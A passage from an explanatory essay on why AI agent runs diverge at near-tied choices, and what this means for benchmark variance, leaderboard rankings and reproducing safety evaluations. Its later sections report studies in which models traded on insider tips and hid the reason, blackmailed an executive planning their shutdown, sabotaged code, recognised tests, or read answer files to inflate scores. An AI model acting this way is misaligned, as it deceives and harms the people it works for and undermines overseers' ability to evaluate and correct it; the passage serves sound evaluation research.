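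Two runs are not enough to show that the wording caused the failure, because either run could still have gone differently after the split. Such early splits are typical. Pairs of runs from DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained for coding, first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0.

### Nearly equal estimates, unequal outcomes

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for a three-day conference and can start by searching near the venue or in the city centre. Before it has any results, it expects a total cost of $500 if it starts near the venue and $502 if it starts in the city centre. If the noise scale is $10, the gap divided by the noise is 0.2, and the agent starts near the venue 55% of the time.

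The venue turns out to be far from the centre. A room near the venue costs $160 a night, or $480 for three nights. A room in the centre costs $150 a night, but the guest also spends $60 a day on taxis.

| First search | Agent's estimate | Actual cost | Chance of starting here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the venue | $500 | $480 | 55% |
| City centre | $502 | $630 | 45% |

Starting in the centre 45% of the time costs an average of $0.90 by the agent's estimates, but the actual average loss is $67.50. The earlier limit on the cost of a flip applies only to the estimated gap, and the estimates here are close because the agent does not know where the venue is. A later check can prevent much of the loss. If the agent looks up the distance before booking and starts again in 80% of the runs that began in the centre, the average loss falls to $13.50.

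*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 502 real forks of this kind from software and machine-learning tasks, where both directions looked reasonable but one later led to a better result. The models saw the task and the record up to the fork. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the options shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The average across 14 models was 62.3% when the record already contained a decisive fact, but 21% when only further work could settle the question. A larger reasoning budget made almost no difference for the two models tested with one, probably because reasoning cannot supply a fact the agent has yet to discover.

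Position bias may explain part of the low score, because a model that always picks the first direction scores zero. Pan and colleagues kept only about 11% of the candidate forks, and one requirement was that the record clearly support one direction. Their results therefore do not measure how often agents meet such forks.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much one step matters by restarting a coding agent many times from different points in its failed runs. The share of restarts that succeed from a given point estimates the agent's chance of success from there. In some runs, one step accounted for at least half of the total drop in that chance, while in others the chance fell gradually over several steps.

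The most damaging steps are hard to recognise even in hindsight. When four language models read the records of 47 failed runs and marked the first mistake, only 7 of their 162 labels matched the step where the chance of success fell most. In many runs the position of that step is uncertain, because Shen and colleagues had at least 32 restarts on both sides of the drop in only 13 runs. They also did not measure whether the agent had nearly chosen something else at that step, so the most damaging steps may not have been near-ties.

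### Where repeated runs split

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.7. The agent had tools to search for documents, retrieve one and submit an answer. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Across all four, 18.8% of tasks diverged by the second step, but the rate was 50.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

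These percentages are more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates. In a separate measure on half of the questions, pairs of Claude runs agreed only 74% of the time at the second step. That would be impossible if at most 6% of all tasks had diverged by then, so the two measures presumably define a change of action differently.

Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on tasks where its runs diverged early and 85.8% on tasks where they diverged late. However, harder questions could cause both the divergence and the errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between the number of different sequences and accuracy remained clear for Gemini 3 Pro, was weak for Llama and GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude.

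The task also affects how often runs split. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the first difference between any two runs had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means all ten runs match, agents scored 0.87 for the sequence of tools they called and 0.69 for the arguments they passed, such as a date or search query.

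Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, for example "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The arguments matched at 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the others. A vague request leaves several reasonable plans open, and the agent may have little reason to prefer one. Yagubyan concludes that ambiguity affects consistency more than the choice of model does.

The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks, because Yagubyan reports the two effects on different scales. On the same scale, ambiguity and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in arguments, although only ambiguity's effect was statistically significant. For the sequence of tools, the choice of model accounts for 15% of the variation and ambiguity for about 5%. Clearer instructions should therefore make an agent's arguments more consistent, but switching models may do more to make its sequence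 of tools consistent.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps. Even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so there were few later steps where runs could first diverge.

Web agents often go wrong when they choose which result to open. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same task from points where both had reached the same state. For most of the agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page, which made up 33% to 79% of first wrong steps.

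### How a choice forms during reasoning

An agent's leading option can change several times before it acts. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks these changes in gpt-oss-20b as it moves through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning before each move at up to 80 points, forced an immediate answer at each one and recorded the probability of each of the four possible moves.

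Across 1,276 decisions, the leading move changed an average of six times during the model's reasoning. In the median decision, the last change came 49% of the way through. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter.

Few of these changes followed the correction of a factual mistake. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the model at each cut about its surroundings, such as whether a wall was next to it. At least one of six such answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of 682 changes. The model went from a best move to a worse one in 161 of the changes, so the moves were not always equally good.

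In another test, Okcu and colleagues added a one-sentence claim at the cut that the second-ranked move was correct, then forced the model to answer. The table covers the 201 cases where the model eventually made a different move in the original run.

| Probability of the eventual move at the cut | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
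| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

The inserted sentence gives the model a reason to switch, whereas a neutral sentence changed the leading move in only 9.6% of cases. In the last row, the inserted sentence usually reversed the choice, even though a move with a probability of 0.95 leads every other move by at least 2.9 logits, far more than a rounding error could overcome. An agent samples its own reasoning, so a sentence in that reasoning that happens to favour one option might have a similar effect. The experiment could not show whether the model would have recovered, because the model had to answer at once.

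#### Weighing the options or defending one

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes use their reasoning to justify a choice they have already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) examined two small reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

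The researchers then pushed those activations towards the opposite decision. With the strongest push, the models that reasoned first changed their action in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Their reasoning often justified the new action. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. After the push, it reasoned that the user must have meant the volume control and set the volume to 100.

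The grid decisions were much less settled at the start. Before any reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 34%, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. This may be because the prompt often makes it obvious whether any available tool fits a request, while a route through a grid takes some working out. Neither experiment sorted decisions by how close the options were at the start, so they do not show how reasoning affects near-ties in particular.

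Repeated runs could help show whether reasoning lets an agent find a real difference between two nearly tied options or leads it to pick one and defend it. If the agent finds a real difference, most runs should end with the same choice. Otherwise, the agent should be confident in each run but choose different options across runs. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning increased position bias more than sensitivity to value, which fits the second pattern better.

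### When different paths lead to the same result

Most splits between runs do not change whether an agent succeeds. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks at a temperature of 0.7. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28, so the result was consistent for 70% of the tasks. The tests accepted any working fix, so runs could take different routes and still pass.

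*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) shows how runs can converge after they diverge. In one simulated household task, an agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. It searched along different routes in eight runs, but once it had found a bottle, it always took it, went to the cabinet, opened it and put the bottle inside. All eight runs succeeded.

Two runs that split at a flipped choice can converge more easily when the early steps are reversible and the task has one clear goal. For example, an agent can go back from the wrong product page but cannot undo an email to the wrong person. Even after the agent goes back, its record usually still includes the detour, so it can still make different choices in two runs that reach the same page. *AgentGA* (2026) describes this path dependence in an agent that builds predictive models, where the first file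 the agent reads affects every later turn.

In Yagubyan's results, conditions in which the sequence of tools was consistent had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% where it varied more. Differences in arguments had no clear relation to success, and many were as minor as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. But when an agent chooses between two hotels, its choice appears in the argument, so two runs can both search, compare and book, yet book different hotels.

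### Measuring consistency over whole runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define separate measures for an agent's results, actions and costs. For results, they calculate the success rate p on each task and average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

This score equals 1 minus twice the chance that, of two independent runs, one succeeds and the other fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Using few runs inflates the score, so with five runs, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

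One measure of consistency in actions compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares their order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. "Search, read, book" and "search, compare, read, book" differ by one insertion, and the longer sequence has four steps, so their consistency is 0.75. The measure for resource use falls as spending, time or the number of calls varies more between runs.

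A flip between two suitable hotels might not change any of these measures, because both bookings can count as successes and both runs can use the same types of action in the same order at the same cost.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare what the actions mean. They take two runs from the same starting point and score each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure is the expected sum of these scores, with later steps discounted:

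U = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

Here dₜ is the score at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.9, the total is 1 for two runs that contradict each other only at the first step and approaches 10 for two that contradict each other at every step. The measure distinguishes a brief divergence from a lasting one. But it compares actions by step number, so if one run takes an extra step and then follows the same path as the other, their later actions can still count as different.

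## Effects on benchmark scores and published comparisons

A benchmark score averages an agent's results over many tasks, so flips on different tasks partly cancel out. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, a single attempt at that task has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). When the results of the N tasks vary independently, the variance of the score from one run of the benchmark is

Var(score) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

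Tasks on which the agent always succeeds or always fails add nothing to the variance of its score. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and an agent succeeds half the time on 100 of them and never varies on the other 400. Each of the 100 has a variance of 0.25, so the sum is 25. Dividing by 500² gives a score variance of 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Two agents with exactly these success rates, run once each, would have scores that differ by 2 points or more about one time in six.

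An agent can have a 50% success rate without facing a near-tied choice. If a task requires 14 correct steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 49% of runs, even though it clearly favours the correct action at every step. A website that times out half the time would also lower an otherwise reliable agent's success rate to about 50%.

Unstable tasks can make up a large part of a benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a simulated user. The model passed the formal checks every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on one, and passed some runs but failed others on the remaining 16. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and about 60% of its variance came from whether the agent passed those checks.

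### Variation between runs on coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this kind, collecting 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three open-weight models at two temperature settings in two scaffolds, the programs that run an agent's loop. They ran each of the 12 configurations on the whole benchmark ten times. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

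Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. Compared with the same model and scaffold at its usual temperature, the standard deviation rose in four cases and stayed the same in two. At temperature zero, it ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and was above 1.5 in three of the six cases. Some of the increases may be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Temperature zero also lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

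The variance formula accounts for most of this noise. When DeepSWE-preview ran in the scaffold used to train it, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks and all five succeeded on 15.5%, so results were mixed on 37.4%. For that share, the formula gives a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and the measured value was 1.5. Mistral's Devstral-2, in the other scaffold, had mixed results on 27.1% of tasks, for which the formula gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1. Independent flips on individual tasks are therefore enough to explain the variation, without any fault that affects a whole run.

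To find out how many runs a comparison needs, let σ be the standard deviation of a single-run score and Δ the true difference between two agents. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues worked this out for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had measured.

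| Standard deviation of one run | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

A published gain of 2 points from one run per agent is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and using a calculation like this one to choose the number of runs. They also recommend reporting, alongside the average, how often at least one of k attempts succeeds and how often all k succeed.

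Repeated runs can inflate a published score if the developer reports only the best one, a practice *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs is on average 2.3 points above the agent's true score.

### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues applied their consistency measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA research tasks, which involve browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy has risen steadily.

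Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. Accuracy rose by 19 points, but with only 26 tasks, the 0.034 rise in consistency could easily be noise. If the agent goes from succeeding in three of five runs to all five on a single task, the consistency score for that task rises from 0.04 to 1, which adds 0.037 to the average.

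Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency, which also covers actions and costs, as 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, the more open-ended benchmark. Its accuracy on GAIA is 62.8%. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

Part of the lag follows from how the researchers define outcome consistency. An agent that always fails counts as fully consistent, so an agent with 17% accuracy can't score below 0.44, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero. The tracker's averages over both benchmarks fit this pattern. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The five agents with accuracies between 44% and 53% score from 0.55 to 0.73, and the four above 74% score from 0.81 to 0.87. As agents improve from very low accuracy towards 50%, the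 outcomes of more tasks can become uncertain, so consistency may fall for a while.

This could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Comparing the models only on tasks with similar success rates would help separate the two explanations.

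The models also ran at different temperatures. The researchers used zero where they could, but users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their defaults. This could make newer models look less consistent, although Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that temperature zero does little to steady a score. Consistency figures from the project's early preprint are too low because an error in the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. For example, four successes in five attempts scored 0 instead of 0.36.

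### Position effects in a published preference finding

Near-ties can also distort findings about what models prefer. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that language models choosing between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film tend to favour the one written by a language model. They called this AI–AI bias. Five models wrote descriptions, and the same five chose between each model-written description and a human-written one, in both orders.

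In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the published counts to see whether each model especially favours its own writing. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

In the 27 runs with usable position records, the model picked the same position in both orders of the options on a median of 40% of items (range 8% to 84%). Position preference also varied between runs of the same model. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice on one day and chose the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

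Because each pair appeared in both orders, items decided by position pull the overall result towards 50%, which can create a false difference between models. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time, 19.5 points less often than the other models chose those same descriptions on average. Llama seemed to undervalue its own writing because position decided 72% of the items when it was choosing, compared with an average of 26% when the other models were. Among the items where a model chose the same description in both orders, Llama favoured its own text by 1.9 points more than the other models did. Mixtral 8x22B seemed to overvalue its own text, choosing it 12.1 points more often than the other models did, but the difference shrank to 0.2 points on the items that position had not decided.

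Dropping the items decided by position is a useful check, but it leaves out the closest choices, where a model may still have a slight preference, so the remaining items don't give an unbiased estimate of the model's preference over the whole set.

The main finding, that models prefer model-written text, still holds because unstable choices move the measured rates towards 50% and make the preference look smaller than it is. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The evidence that models favour their own text over other models' text is much weaker. Across all three datasets, the estimated preference was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. These results cover only models released by 2024.

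### Rankings built from pairwise votes

Some leaderboards rank models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Chatbot Arena, the best known, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a score. The difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. The formula is the same as for a choice between two options with a noise scale of 1, but here the options are two models' answers and the chooser is a voter or a judge model. When the answers are almost equally good, each vote is close to a coin toss. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models takes about 780 direct votes if one truly wins 55% of them, and about 19,600 if it wins 51%.

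When models are nearly tied, a ranking still has to put one of them first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the result. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. The answers in the dropped comparisons looked similar in content, and rankings were easier to change when the gaps between scores were narrow.

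A follow-up, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026), analyzed 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Reversing three well-chosen votes or removing five changed the leader, which means that the top two models were practically tied. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have taken part in about 1,800 comparisons, and its number of wins would vary by about 20 by chance alone. Random changes barely affected the ranking, so the result does not imply that a few careless voters would often overturn it.

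Confidence intervals show such a tie. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the challenger to lead by enough to separate the two models' 95% intervals, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. Rankings from MTBench, where experts judged a fixed set of prompts, were more robust. Changing the leader there took 46 reversals among 3,355 votes.

#### What to do with ties

The standard Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counts each tie as one win for each model and each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model. Another option is to drop the ties. Suppose model A wins 40% of comparisons, model B wins 20% and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties gives A a win rate of 60%, while dropping them gives 67%. Both methods rank two models in the same order, but in a larger group with different tie rates, the choice of method could change the ranking.

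*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings performed poorly when many comparisons ended in draws. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also uses the Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability. Neither Bradley–Terry nor Davidson can recover ties hidden by a forced choice. If a judge model always picks the first of two equal answers, its votes look decisive and favor the model whose answers appear first more often.

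### More runs or more tasks

Whether repeated runs make a score more trustworthy depends on what the score is meant to measure. One reading concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. The other treats them as a sample and asks how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, which adds uncertainty about whether the sample happened to be easy or hard. For the second reading, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the formula

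Var(score) = (B + W/R) / N

Here B is the variance of the success rates between tasks, W is the average of p(1 − p), and R is the number of runs per task. More runs per task shrink only the part due to W.

In the earlier example with 500 tasks, if the agent always succeeds on 200 and always fails on 200, B is 0.2 and W is 0.05. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation of the score on those tasks from 1 point to 0.3. For new tasks, it reduces the standard deviation only from 2.2 points to 2.0, and more runs can't bring it much lower.

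Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for 16 models, with five runs on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on 80% of the problems. Repeating the runs without limit would therefore have narrowed the confidence intervals for performance on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem to estimate how much results vary, then using the rest of the budget to test more problems.

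Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

This advice may not carry over to agents. The models in the experiment wrote a single program at a temperature of 0.3, and few problems were of medium difficulty for them. Repetition would be more useful for an agent whose tasks have more uncertain outcomes. At the opposite extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested coding agents 52 times each on one task. That design can measure variation on the task precisely but can't show how the agents would compare on other tasks.

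Repeated runs also help more when two agents attempt the same tasks, because comparing their scores task by task cancels out much of the variation in task difficulty. Suppose both agents have the figures above, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.9. With one run per task on separate sets of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On a shared set of 500 tasks, the standard deviation is 1.7 points with one run per task and 1.0 with ten.

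### Errors that every run shares

Running more seeds averages out only the variation between seeds. If every run uses the same wording, and that wording suits one agent, that agent's average score will stay too high however many seeds are run. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between the average scores for equivalent wordings, and 1.5 points between runs of the same wording. After 100 runs of a single wording, the estimate of the average score across all wordings still has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Ten runs, each with a different wording, reduce it to 0.8 points.

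Tests of agents therefore need to sample different wordings as well as different seeds. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, and agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, according to the tracker. These figures may overstate the loss, because the researchers cap the ratio at 100% on each benchmark, so a chance gain on one benchmark can't offset a chance loss on the other. Option order is easier to control when there are only two options, because a test can use both orders equally often.

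The same reasoning applies to any other feature that a test holds fixed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates scenarios, the tasks within each scenario and repeated runs of each task, so that many runs of a few scenarios aren't mistaken for broad evidence. In the AI–AI bias data, results for different pairings of writer and judge varied about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent. Żatuchin calculates that a study with five models and 200 choices per pairing would have a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point preference for a model's own text. Raising that chance to 85% would take 3,000 choices per pairing, or 75,000 in total. Using eight models with 200 choices per pairing would raise it to 86% with 12,800 choices in total.

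Sampling wordings, orders and models does not remove errors in the test itself. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys. When they audited their GAIA set-up, they found that agents could read the correct answers in a file in their working directory or look them up in public copies of the benchmark. They removed the answers from the file, blocked the common copies and published corrected scores.

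## Whether safety findings can be reproduced

Researchers test for harmful behaviour by putting a model in a scenario where it could do something wrong, running the scenario many times and reporting how often the model does so. If the model strongly favours one action, a second team using a slightly different prompt should get a similar rate. If the model is nearly indifferent between the options, the two teams can get very different rates even if neither made a mistake.

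One well-known scenario has proved hard to reproduce. In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 trade stocks for a struggling company and gave it an illegal tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid its reason. Early attempts to reproduce the trading failed, but Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy later succeeded, as they report in *Chat Bankman-Fried*.

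### One dilemma in 36 versions

In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of the Aithos Foundation measured how much the result depends on the wording. They wrote 36 versions of the scenario, four for each of nine kinds of change. Some versions renamed the AI agent, its manager, the company or the stock. Others changed the punctuation, formatting or sentence structure, and some were complete rewrites. They ran each version 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

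GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often broke the law, at rates that depended on the version. Llama's highest and lowest rates differed by 88.7 percentage points.

Even the company's name made a large difference. Llama traded illegally in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners, 53% for Granite Capital, 77% for WhiteStone and 88% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per name, the 95% confidence intervals are about 37% to 49% for Meridian and 85% to 92% for Phoenix. Two teams that happened to pick those two names would publish results that seem to contradict each other, and running more trials would strengthen the apparent contradiction by narrowing the intervals.

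Chance cannot explain a spread of 88.7 points. If all 36 versions had the same true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 12 points. But the spread tends to grow with the number of versions, so a spread over 36 versions is not comparable with a spread over five.

Some of the changes may not have been trivial. In one full rewrite, a stock that "will skyrocket" became one that "should jump significantly", which slightly weakens the temptation. Changing the company names is a cleaner test because it gives the model no reason to act differently.

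Other safety tests show smaller and less regular effects. *In Other Words*, a five-day project from mid-2026, tested 14 models on questions from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, reworded in 26 ways. On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more when questions were reworded than when they were repeated unchanged. The difference was less clear on the other two tests, and more capable models were not generally steadier. The project used only two or three original questions per test and four runs per rewording, so it could have missed moderate effects.

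### What a rate near zero leaves open

A model that refuses in all 300 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Similarly, if 8% of all possible wordings cause a violation, a random sample of 36 versions would include none of them about 5% of the time.

A rate near zero also doesn't show how close the model is to acting. Influences such as wording are easier to compare by their effect on the odds, which are the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. Llama's rate moved by 88.7 percentage points, which requires its odds to change by a factor of at least 280. The table shows how a change of that size would affect two models that both look safe.

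| True rate | Chance of no violations in 300 runs | Rate if the odds rise tenfold | Rate if the odds rise 280-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 0.001% | 0.03% |

A test of 300 runs will usually fail to distinguish these models, although a strong wording effect could change the behavior of only one of them. Researchers can tell them apart by giving the models reasons to misbehave and checking whether the rate of misbehavior changes.

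*From 8B to Frontier* uses a blackmail scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. The model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the model no way to achieve its goals except blackmail, so the blackmail rate applies only to that kind of situation.

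The newer experiment tested 22 models under up to five sets of instructions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs, even when the models were told that all strategies were acceptable or that no human would see their actions. In Anthropic's original test, the older Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

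These results are better evidence that the models are far from choosing blackmail than a zero rate under one prompt would be. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, which may partly explain its refusals. A zero rate can also mean that a model is unable to carry out the blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier* suggests this for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that never blackmailed the executive but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of another scenario. In Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, frontier models fail in other ways, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model's distance from one harmful act is therefore weak evidence of its distance from others.

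### When the published wording is unusual

Some models misbehave most on the exact text researchers have published. For Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, researchers wrote 200 new versions of the insider-trading scenario, in four length groups, and ran each version 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs on the published text, with little variation, but almost never on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs on the published text and at similar rates on versions of similar length, but rarely on much shorter or longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

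Aithos suspects that newer models were trained on the published scenario and learned to continue it as the original did. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some models trained before the scenario was published also misbehaved most on wordings close to it. Aithos suggests that the published text may have combined length, structure and framing effectively.

Selection could produce the same pattern. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that elicit the behaviour they are looking for. If they tried several and kept the most effective, most rewordings would produce lower rates, even in models that had never seen the original. The much shorter versions might also have put less pressure on the model, in which case the change was not trivial.

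Llama's choices were far from even on both the published text and the much shorter versions. It nearly always traded on one and nearly always refused on the other.

### Refusals that change with the seed

Models sometimes refuse a request in one run and comply with the same request, worded identically, in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, running each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label differed across the five seeds.

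| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips were between a refusal and partial compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 runs of each request for an average of 24.9% of requests. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the figure fell to 11.4%, the share of requests that received full compliance in some runs but not others.

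Flip rates measured over five runs look higher than those measured over two. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but five runs include at least one disagreement 23% of the time.

At temperature zero, rounding errors are a likely source of flips, since Larsen processed the requests in batches without deterministic settings. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to 17.6%.

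The grader was another source of flips. It gave different labels to identical text for 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five responses were all the same, so the grader alone caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips, well over half the total. That estimate is uncertain because responses that vary may be easier or harder to label. For Llama, the grader changed its label on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical responses, so most of Llama's flips probably reflect real differences in the responses.

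Flips were most common where the rule is unclear. In a breakdown by keyword, 89% of 112 requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Many people would also disagree about whether quoting a long passage from a novel is harmful, so a model may have reasons on both sides.

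Larsen also found that responses were less stable for requests with higher compliance rates. This is partly an arithmetic effect, because the models refused most requests, so a higher compliance rate usually meant a more even split between complying and refusing. The experiment covered only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be more stable.

### Changes that give the model a reason

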